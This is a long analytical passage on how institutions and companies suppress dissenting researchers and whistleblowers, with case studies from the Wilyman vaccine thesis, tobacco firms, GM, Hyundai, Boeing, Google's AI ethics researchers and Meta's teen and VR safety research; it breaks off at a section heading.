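Martin's judgement drew much heavier criticism after he supervised a doctoral thesis by Judy Wilyman, an opponent of Australia's vaccination policy. The University of Wollongong awarded the degree in December 2015. The following month *The Australian* attacked the thesis on its front page, and more than 2,000 people eventually signed a petition against it.

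Martin (2017), in *Defending university integrity*, argued that the university had followed its rules with particular care. Three vaccination experts had commented on a draft, and the university had brought in a third examiner, as it does when the first two differ significantly. He also described years of harassment by Stop the Australian Vaccination Network, a citizens' group that wrote to organisers to get vaccine critics' talks cancelled and targeted Wilyman before she had finished her research. He acknowledged that he might be biased because his own reputation was at stake.

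The thesis drew serious scientific objections. Durrheim and Jones (2016), in *Public health and the necessary limits of academic freedom*, criticised Wilyman for repeating discredited claims that vaccines cause autism and for alleging, without evidence, that the World Health Organization and drug companies had conspired to promote vaccines. Jones worked in Wollongong's own science and medicine faculty. In 2019 four immunisation researchers published a longer critique in the journal *Vaccine*. According to Hendrie (2019), in *Immunisation researchers re-open anti-vaccination PhD debate*, they found that Wilyman had chosen her references selectively and ignored key studies of safety and effectiveness. The examiners were all social scientists, and the researchers noted that the arguments could seem plausible to someone without specialist knowledge. By then Wilyman had been a paid expert witness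 in at least four court cases between parents who disagreed about vaccinating their children.

Wilyman accused the researchers of helping to suppress academic research. They were not doing so by Martin's own criterion, since a journal article is the accepted way to answer a scientist. The attempts to have talks cancelled are much closer to suppression. Complaints to the university are harder to classify, because a university is responsible for the standard of its degrees.

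Before the row began, Martin had published four signs that criticism of a research student is part of a campaign rather than genuine concern about quality. One is that the critics assume any finding contrary to their beliefs must be wrong or dangerous. But an immunologist has good evidence for rejecting the claim that vaccines cause autism, and a false claim about vaccines can be dangerous. Because this sign does not separate well-founded confidence from prejudice, anyone who relies on it will find suppression wherever experts are confident. Martin also complained that *The Australian* had misrepresented the thesis as a conspiracy theory, but Hendrie quotes a passage in which Wilyman attributed the declaration of the 2009 swine flu pandemic to a secret committee with ties to companies that stood to profit.

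The University of Waikato blog post *a new critical analysis of the Wilyman thesis* (2019) says the critique reflects badly on Martin and the university as well as on Wilyman. The critique does not refute Martin's theory, which predicts attacks on dissenters whether or not they are right. Vaccination even seems to meet the theory's two conditions, since nearly all the experts agree and an organised movement opposes them. The episode is mainly a reason to be cautious about cases that only Martin or the dissenter has described. Martin has continued to write about the subject, and in 2018 he published a book on what he calls a campaign to denigrate, harass and censor Australian critics of vaccination.

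### How suppression can backfire

Attacks on critics can draw attention to what they were saying. The best-known example comes from outside science. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the Californian coast included a picture of her house. Before the lawsuit the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity it had more than 420,000.

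Jansen and Martin argue that such a reaction depends on people learning about the attempt at censorship and thinking it unjust. Powerful groups have five ways to prevent this:

- They can hide what they have done.
- They can discredit the target, as the American Dental Association's dossier did to George Waldbott.
- They can give a harmless explanation, blame someone else or play down the consequences.
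- They can refer the matter to a court or an inquiry, which makes the outcome look fair.
- They can threaten or reward the people involved.

Critics can counter each method by exposing the censorship, showing that the target is credible and explaining why the treatment was unfair. Jansen and Martin also advise them to resist threats and rewards, and to seek public support instead of relying on official procedures. But official procedures can help critics, because a hearing can force an employer to produce evidence. William Marcus, the toxicologist whom the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed, won his job back through an official procedure.

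As Martin pointed out in 1999, an organisation that relies on expert agreement attacks dissenters to preserve the impression that all the experts agree. It has a particular reason to fear exposure, because people who learn of the attack may suspect that the agreement came from pressure and not from the evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission took that risk when it left out the favourable reviews of Thomas Mancuso's radiation study.

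Backfire is still the exception. Jansen and Martin acknowledge that the famous examples have no control group, because completely successful censorship leaves nothing to study. Many cases fall between backfire and complete censorship. In 1996, the journalist Nicky Hager published a book about Echelon, an electronic spying system run by the United States and four allies, but it reached only a small audience. Most of the public knew nothing about the system until Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

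If employers expect a backlash, a protest movement may change how they punish critics as well as how often. A public dismissal becomes risky, while letting a contract lapse or paying for a confidential settlement attracts less attention. But enforcing a confidential settlement can also bring bad publicity. Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut settled a lawsuit with Phillip Bonaffini, whose wife had died after catching an infection during heart surgery there, on condition that he not discuss the case. When the *Chicago Tribune* quoted him in a 2002 article on hospital infections, the hospital sued him. It withdrew the suit after national news coverage made it look heartless.

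## Tobacco, cars and aircraft since 1984: evidence from inside companies

Few of Martin's cases came from inside companies, where a manager could end an employee's work without anyone outside hearing of it. Lawsuits, inquiries and legislators later made internal files from several large companies public. The tobacco files revealed suppression that had stayed secret for about ten years. The General Motors and Boeing files showed some pressure on critics, but also many warnings that managers ignored or misunderstood without trying to silence anyone.

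### Philip Morris and the nicotine laboratory

In 1980 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain the same way without straining the heart. DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele first tested nicotine on rats to establish its effects.

In DeNoble and Mele's main experiment, rats could press two levers, one that did nothing and one that injected nicotine into a vein. The rats learned to press the nicotine lever and kept pressing it. The researchers then gave some rats a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not seek nicotine. Rats given a drug that blocked its effects only in the rest of the body kept pressing. The rats were therefore drawn to nicotine by its effects on the brain.

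DeNoble told his managers that rats' willingness to work for nicotine did not prove addiction, and the rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine. But working to get a drug is a typical sign that the drug has potential for abuse, and Philip Morris publicly denied that nicotine was addictive.

Nobody outside the company could check that denial against the rat experiments. DeNoble described the secrecy around them in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, prepared for the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies. The animals arrived at night or in the early morning, only senior managers could get copies of his reports, and for two years he could not discuss the details with other scientists in the building.

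In January 1983 the company let DeNoble submit a paper on the experiment to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it. That July his managers told him to withdraw it. On 5 April 1984 his supervisor, Jim Charles, praised the laboratory's work, then closed the laboratory and told DeNoble to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. When DeNoble went back the next week to open a safe, the cages and all the data were gone.

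Philip Morris treated DeNoble fairly gently. He could take a much lesser job, accept a cash settlement or stay on the payroll while he looked for work. He had accused no one, and had sketched a cigarette filter that might use his findings. The company was trying to suppress his research and had little reason to punish him, which is one reason the episode attracted no attention.

Accounts differ somewhat on why Philip Morris said it was closing the laboratory. DeNoble recalled in court testimony hearing that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994), Charles told him it was strictly a business decision, although DeNoble had already heard that his data could be dangerous to the company. The two accounts also give different dates for a meeting in New York at which an executive asked why he should "risk a billion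 dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". In both accounts, company lawyers went through the laboratory's records after that meeting, when smokers were beginning to sue. One smoker, Rose Cipollone, filed her case on 1 August 1983, within weeks of the paper's withdrawal.

Philip Morris would not discuss the story with the Los Angeles Times. It said in a written statement, reported in Deseret News' *firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*, that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had appeared in print. He had indeed published a paper in 1981. But according to DeNoble, his managers encouraged him to publish only one study, in which rats behaved normally after their nicotine stopped. Charles called this result "most important" for the company and the industry because it suggested that nicotine caused no physical dependence.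 When Mele found that rats needed higher doses over time, another feature of addictive drugs, the company refused to let him publish.

This comparison applies the double-standard test to findings instead of people. It works unusually well here because the same two scientists did both studies in the same laboratory, so differences in competence or temperament cannot explain why the company liked one study and suppressed the other.

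DeNoble and Mele had both signed lifelong secrecy agreements. DeNoble accepted that a company may delay publication to protect a patent, but thought Philip Morris was hiding these results only because it disliked them. In 1986 he and Mele presented some of their work at two scientific meetings without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company sent a former colleague to the second meeting to photograph them. The company's lawyer threatened action in the next letter. DeNoble and Mele, who had resubmitted the lever paper, withdrew it again, and no journal has ever published it.

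The story became public largely by luck. DeNoble had told Jack Henningfield, a friend from his postdoctoral days, about the paper in 1983. By 1994 Henningfield worked at the National Institute on Drug Abuse. When David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), mentioned a rumour about rats and nicotine, Henningfield remembered what DeNoble had told him. A congressional subcommittee persuaded Philip Morris to waive the secrecy agreements, and the two scientists testified that April.

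By then the delay had probably affected at least one lawsuit. In 1988 the jury in the Cipollone case found Philip Morris not liable, partly because the jurors did not believe that Rose Cipollone was addicted. One of her family's lawyers later said the paper would have helped their case.

A federal judge ruled in 2006 that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* reproduces a heading from her ruling that refers specifically to evidence that nicotine is addictive. But she found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

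### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand became head of research at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, in 1989. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections*, Wigand (2007) described a 1989 meeting at which the parent company's scientists talked openly about addiction and disease. A company lawyer who had not attended then cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half. From 1990, lawyers also reviewed scientific reports before they became permanent records, so someone who obtained the files might have found nothing remarkable in them.

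In August 1992 Wigand received a draft government report that classed coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco, as a cause of cancer. He urged the company's president, Thomas Sandefur, to remove it at once. Sandefur told him to look for a substitute but, according to Wigand, kept coumarin in the tobacco because removing it would hurt sales. Wigand put his objections in a memo. The company fired him in March 1993, when Sandefur became chief executive.

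Wigand attributes his dismissal to the memo. Brown & Williamson's lawyer said the company had fired him for being untruthful and abusing co-workers, and that its use of coumarin had been entirely safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. The evidence does not settle why he was fired. Wigand had argued with Sandefur about many things, so they may simply have fallen out. But the company agreed to give him a positive performance evaluation when he left. Although employers sometimes do that to part quietly with a difficult manager, the evaluation fits poorly with the later accusations.

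In September 1993 the company sued Wigand for telling another employee his salary, and stopped his severance pay and health insurance. One of his daughters had a serious medical condition. To get the benefits back, he signed a new agreement not to discuss the company's internal affairs unless one of its lawyers was present or had approved his statements.

The agreement also deterred CBS, which had never signed it. In August 1995 Wigand gave an interview to the network's *60 Minutes*. CBS's lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for inducing him to break his contract, according to the American Journalism Review, and management dropped the story. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand again, and its investigators and publicists distributed a 500-page dossier on him to the press.

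The company's lawyer told reporters that Wigand had faced accusations of shoplifting, spousal abuse and failure to pay child support. Wigand's lawyer replied that the accusers had withdrawn all three. The *Wall Street Journal* found "scant evidence" for the company's claims, as 60 Minutes reported when it finally broadcast the interview. Most of these claims had no bearing on whether coumarin was safe or what Sandefur had said about nicotine, although a record of dishonesty could matter in judging a witness. Wigand also received death threats, though his testimony does not establish who sent them.

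The *Journal* published Wigand's sealed court testimony in January 1996. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit in June 1997, after state attorneys general threatened to leave settlement talks with the industry unless it did.

The attacks on Wigand grew worse as outside pressure on the industry increased, as Martin's theory predicts. But tobacco companies no longer had a monopoly on expertise about the dangers of smoking, since most independent doctors and government scientists had accepted for decades that it caused disease. Wigand threatened the industry because he could testify that its executives knew this too, which mattered greatly in lawsuits. An insider can threaten a company even after the science is settled, if the company still controls the evidence of what it knew.

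Wigand's long silence also shows how few such people may come forward. He told Congress that he would probably have spoken out after a year at the company if he had been sure his family would be protected. Instead he stayed three more years, earning $300,000 a year. He was speaking in support of a bill to protect whistleblowers, so he had a reason to emphasise his fear over his salary.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

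The car industry is harder to study because, as Martin observed, it produced few known cases. The best evidence from inside it came after General Motors (GM) decided in January 2014 to recall Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars. Their ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was being driven, which stalled the engine and could disable the airbags. *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch* (Guarino, 2014) reported at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

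GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired the former federal prosecutor Anton Valukas to find out why a recall had taken so long. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) reports that he was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* notes that his team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents. GM was paying Valukas, which makes his criticisms of the company more credible but calls for some caution about his finding that its top executives knew little about the defect.

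Valukas traced much of the delay to an early mistake. According to a passage quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, GM's engineers classed the fault as a non-safety issue because they thought a driver whose engine stalled could still steer to the side of the road. They had not understood that the airbags might also fail. Because GM regarded the fault as an inconvenience, it treated cost as a good reason not to fix it.

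In November 2004, engineers took possible solutions for GM's faulty ignition switch to two committees, which did nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did not carry it out. The switch passed through so many committees that he could not work out who had made the decisions. "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility," he wrote, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

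Staff were also nervous about putting safety concerns in writing. Steven Oakley, who drafted a notice to dealers about the Cobalt in 2005, told Valukas's team that GM generally avoided the word "stall" in such notices because it was a "hot" word that might suggest the car needed a recall. Without the word, the notice would have given dealers and regulators less reason to see a danger.

Oakley also said that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced his predecessor, Courtland Kelley, out of the job for doing so. Kelley had earlier run a GM programme that inspected new cars. He repeatedly reported defects in other models, and sued the company in 2003 under Michigan's whistleblower law, claiming that it had sidelined him. GM denied wrongdoing, and a court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether he was right.

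Oakley's belief may have been mistaken, since no court or inquiry has compared Kelley's treatment with that of similar managers, but it still affected how Oakley did his job. This is rare direct evidence of self-censorship inside a car company, and it came out only because investigators were asking about a different defect.

GM announced that Valukas had found "no conspiracy or cover-up", in a press release reprinted by The Gentleman Racer. Fifteen employees left the company, and GM disciplined five others. GM also added 35 safety investigators and started a programme called Speak Up for Safety, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the report, one senator praised Barra's response and called GM's workers victims of "outrageously incompetent management".

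Incompetence is the better explanation for most of the delay. Valukas found that committees had failed to act, but he found no engineer whom GM had punished for warning about the switch. Outside pressure was weak until the recall, so managers had little public criticism to fear. Outsiders could also buy and test the cars, whereas they could not run tests on Philip Morris's rats. During a lawsuit, an engineer hired by the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. This discovery helped force the recall.

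A later case at Hyundai looks more like retaliation. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea, told American regulators in 2016 that the company was too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. Hyundai fired him that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. The accusation had some basis, because he had taken internal documents, but those documents were also his evidence of the danger. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties over their recalls. The US road safety regulator awarded Kim more than $24 million in November 2021, its first payment to a whistleblower.

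### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor played a central part in both accidents. Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drew on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certified the aircraft, suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

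This defence depended on rules that left much of the checking to Boeing. The FAA authorised some of the company's employees to approve work on its behalf, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 they sometimes raised concerns inside the company without passing them to the FAA. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the committee findings quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

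A whistleblower gave the committee a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, conducted while they were certifying the MAX. In it, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure. The figure does not measure retaliation, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the survey took place two years before the first crash, when there was no public campaign against the aircraft and almost nobody outside the company was asking how Boeing treated its safety staff.

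The best-documented individual warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory in Washington State. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that exhausted employees were making mistakes and bypassing procedures. He recommended stopping the production line for a time. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to give people time off.

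Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. According to Pierson, when he said that the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Campbell wrote afterwards that he was already taking action, but production continued to increase. Pierson retired early that August. After the first crash he tried several times to reach Boeing's lead investigator but failed, and in December he wrote to the chief executive.

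Pierson could email the head of the programme, Campbell, who answered him, and the House Transportation Committee did not report that Boeing had penalised him. The case is therefore better described as management rejecting a warning than as suppression. Pierson worked in production and knew nothing about the design fault, so his warning did not predict the software failure. But newspaper reports from that September support his account of the factory, where unfinished aircraft were piling up and tens of thousands of tasks were behind schedule.

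Later evidence of retaliation at Boeing is stronger. Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety management, and an expert panel began work in March 2023. It held more than 250 interviews and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents. The panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, found that employees doubted whether they could use the company's safety reporting systems without retaliation. Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit that certified work for the FAA, but managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay or by ranking them for temporary lay-offs.

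Some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024) reported that others said managers had treated them differently and sometimes reassigned them. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibited retaliation. The employees and Boeing may both be right, because a written ban does little to stop a manager from giving somebody a slightly smaller raise. Such a penalty is also hard to detect from outside, and even the employee may not be certain it was one.

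By September 2024 the FAA had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case accusing Boeing of deceiving the FAA about the MAX, after the Justice Department agreed to drop it in return for further payments and spending on safety. Boeing will therefore not face a criminal trial in that case, where its employees might have testified in public.

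### Hidden suppression and ordinary failure

The cases differ in how much outsiders could check and how hard they were pressing at the time.

| Case | Who could check the company | Outside pressure at the time | What happened to the dissenter | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNoble and Mele, Philip Morris, 1983–86 | Nobody outside | Growing number of lawsuits | Laboratory closed, paper withdrawn twice, legal threats | A friend's recollection and Congress, 1994 |
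| Wigand, Brown & Williamson, 1993–97 | Nobody outside until documents leaked | Intense from 1994 | Dismissal for disputed reasons, lawsuits, dossier | Leaked testimony, 1996 |
| Kelley, GM, about 2003 | Regulator and independent engineers | Weak | Sidelined, by his account | His lawsuit, then the 2014 inquiry |
| Kim, Hyundai, 2016 | Regulators and independent engineers | Some, over earlier recalls | Dismissal | His own report to regulators |
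| Pierson, Boeing, 2018 | FAA, partly through Boeing's own staff | Weak until the first crash | No known penalty; early retirement | His testimony to Congress, 2019 |
| Certifying staff, Boeing, 2016–24 | FAA, partly through the same staff | Weak, then intense after the crashes | Reported pressure, missed raises and reassignment | Leaked survey and panel interviews |

Suppression in the tobacco industry was clearly hidden from outsiders. Anyone counting cases in 1993 would have missed DeNoble and Mele, although their employer had closed their laboratory and twice made them withdraw a paper. In the four-factor model, the share of punishments that became known was close to zero until Congress intervened.

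The evidence about cars is weaker. Kelley's dispute came after Martin had written about the industry, so he did not overlook it. It does show how easily such a case could be missed, since Kelley attracted little notice for a decade despite having filed a public lawsuit. But two cases from an industry with millions of employees are almost no evidence of how often it punishes critics. Investigators usually open a company's files after people have died or sued, and those companies may well be worse than the rest.

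Asking whether managers understood that the information was dangerous to them helps separate suppression from ordinary failure. Philip Morris got rid of its rat experiments because its lawyers understood the danger. GM's engineers had misclassified the ignition fault, and its committees let proposals lapse without realising how serious the fault was. Campbell understood Pierson's warning and overruled it, but he did not try to keep Pierson quiet.

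The Boeing case also complicates the two-condition theory. The company had a near-monopoly on expertise about the MAX, but its certifying staff reported pressure well before any public challenge. Production schedules and costs gave managers enough reason to pressure them. Public challenge came after the crashes and led to the inquiries in which employees described what had been happening.

Suppressing dissent can also cause failures that later look ordinary. If Oakley was right about why Kelley lost his job, GM did not need to silence anyone over the Cobalt, because Oakley, who was responsible for describing the fault to dealers, had already learned to be careful about what he said.

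## Google and Meta since 2020: research on the harms of their own products

Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers specifically to look for harm in their own products, whereas Philip Morris's scientists had found evidence of addiction while pursuing a different goal. Because finding problems was part of the job at Google and Meta, managers could not easily call an unwelcome result disloyal.

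The companies also held most of the data. Outside engineers could test GM's cars, but a university psychologist who asks teenagers about Instagram cannot see what the app showed them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a data-sharing project that Meta began in 2018 gave academics very little usable information, and Meta disabled the accounts of some researchers who tried to collect their own data. Neither company had an expertise monopoly in Martin's sense, because many respected experts worked elsewhere, but those experts depended on the companies for data.

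### Timnit Gebru and the language-model paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues, inside and outside Google, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was about large language models, which learn to produce language from huge collections of text. It warned about their environmental impact and the biases they pick up, among other things. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a copy from the linguist Emily Bender, one of the co-authors outside Google.

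Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Platformer published her message to colleagues and the account that Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, sent to staff in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months the policy staff only asked for updates. Then a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them. She sent a detailed response, which she said Google ignored.

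Dean replied that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said the reviewers later decided that it left out research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. He afterwards complained to staff that its environmental data was wrong by nearly a factor of a hundred, according to *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). Gebru defended the figure she had cited.

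An error that large would justify asking for a correction. But Gebru had asked what she could change, and Google did not lift its order to withdraw the paper. The double-standard test requires knowing how Google treated other late papers. Dean said the company had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru or her Google co-authors, so it had not been blocking the team's work in general.

Gebru had set conditions for staying at Google, including being told the names of everyone consulted about the paper. Dean said she had offered to work out a leaving date if Google refused. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had not resigned and had meant to discuss the matter after her holiday, according to Information Age. Google ended her employment at once, although even by Dean's account she had offered to leave at a later date.

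According to Gebru's account in Fortune (2020), her managers justified this by saying that her message to an internal group for women and their allies was inconsistent with a manager's duties. In the message, she had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. Much of the message was about the order to retract the paper, so it does not give Google a reason unconnected with the dispute, although a company may reasonably discipline a manager for such a message.

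A version of the paper still came out in January 2021, without Google's name on it. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru.

### Margaret Mitchell and the review of sensitive topics

Google had begun tightening its control over research papers several months before Gebru left. Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported in December 2020 that researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up "sensitive topics". The dozens of topics included China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. The reporters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

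They found three papers that Google's reviewers had asked authors to soften:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they need not hide real problems. A draft had warned of disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.
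- A paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- A third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data from the text they learned from. Its authors removed a discussion of the legal risks after more than 100 emails with reviewers.

Nicholas Carlini, an author of the third paper, later told hundreds of colleagues what the lawyers had changed. According to Dastin and Dave, they had replaced "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and had required the authors to delete the finding that the models leaked copyrighted text. Google replied that it did not object to the subject and had corrected legal terms that were used inaccurately. That could explain why the lawyers also removed "breach", but "concerns" is not a legal term. The central result still appeared, so this was a milder form of censorship than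 the order to Gebru. Dean also said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year.

Mitchell told Reuters that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their quality would be censorship. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*). She had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021).

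Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. It told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Like Kim Gwang-ho at Hyundai, she had given her employer a real ground for action while gathering evidence against it. Under the "but-for" standard, the question is whether Google would have fired anyone who moved those files. Outsiders would need Google's records of similar breaches to answer that.

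On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, it told staff it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure but did not release the findings. Dean apologised for how the company handled the matter. He admitted the sensitive-topics review was confusing and asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Google also promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Clearer rules might have prevented the confusion over Gebru's deadline, but a reviewer could still ask for a positive tone.

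William Huesman, a former Google sales director, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that his supervisor had subjected him to racial hostility and retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Executive Sues After Resigning, Alleges Anti-White Bias* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, listed this as a whistleblower case because Huesman said he had reported the supervisor's misconduct, including drunkenness at work. Reporting such misconduct can be whistleblowing, but this complaint has little to do with the safety of Google's products.

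### Frances Haugen and the Instagram studies

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) began publishing stories based on internal documents from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the next month. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, provided the documents. One story described research on teenagers' mental health that the company had not shared with academics or lawmakers who asked for it. In March 2021, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health.

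Facebook released two sets of the slides with its own comments on each one. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* covers a survey in six countries. The survey first asked people whether they had recently had certain problems anywhere in their lives, then asked some of those who said yes whether Instagram had made a problem better or worse. The second set combines a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers with interviews and focus groups. Several widely quoted figures came from very few people.

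| Reported finding | Who it was based on | Facebook's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls | Fewer than 150 girls who had already reported a body-image problem | The figure does not apply to all girls; 22% of those asked said Instagram helped and 45.5% saw no effect |
| 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram | 16 of about 2,600 teenagers surveyed | The calculation left out teenagers who said none of their problems began on Instagram |
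| Teenagers blame Instagram, unprompted, for more anxiety and depression | 40 teenagers chosen because they had struggled | The discussion guide asked how social media could make mental health worse |

These objections are largely sound. Even if the 150 girls had been a random sample, the true share for whom Instagram made things worse could have been between about 25 and 40 per cent. The research also measured only what teenagers believed about Instagram's effect on them. Outside researchers had doubts too. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Michigan Public (2021) that large studies of young people's media use had mostly found no link with well-being.

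But Facebook's defence has the same weaknesses. Its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), stressed in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls affected said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Teenagers' opinions cannot show that Instagram does good if they cannot show that it causes harm. The slides are better evidence of what Facebook's researchers had told their colleagues than of how Instagram affects teenagers.

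In 2020, Facebook researchers and the survey firm Nielsen ran an experiment, called Project Mercury, to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings, in a lawsuit by American school districts, allege that the company then shut down the study.

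TechSpot reports that managers blamed the result on negative press coverage of social media, while at least one researcher argued that it showed a causal effect. The managers' objection had some merit, because people in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and say that they do. That was a good reason to design a better experiment. The filings present the plaintiffs' case, but if they are accurate, Facebook criticised the leaked slides for not measuring cause and effect a year after ending a study that tried to do so.

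### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research on the safety of its virtual reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who made disclosures.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said she was the first researcher assigned to study whether Meta's virtual reality software was safe for children. The company hired her for this in 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. A company lawyer told her which studies she could do and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. Savage wanted to find out what share of children experienced bullying, sexual approaches and other harms in virtual reality, but Meta would not allow it. She felt that pushing further would put her job at risk.

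Sattizahn had been able to collect such data on users in general. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of headset users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, but gives no sample size. The most common harm was rudeness, which 39 per cent reported, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. Women who had experienced harm were about twice as likely as men to say it had caused anxiety or stress. Sattizahn said that after these studies Meta removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm because it considered the answers too risky to have. In written answers to senators, he added that lawyers had ruled out whole studies for the same reason.

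The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger child in his family through Meta's headsets. According to a Washington Post report summarised by PBS (2025), Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the boy's account. Privacy rules can justify deleting a recording of a child, but they would not explain why the final report could not describe the allegation without naming him.

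Meta denies that it hides its research. After more documents came out in 2026, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company was proud of its transparent research and had used it to introduce protections such as special accounts for teenagers, according to The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

### Stopping research instead of punishing researchers

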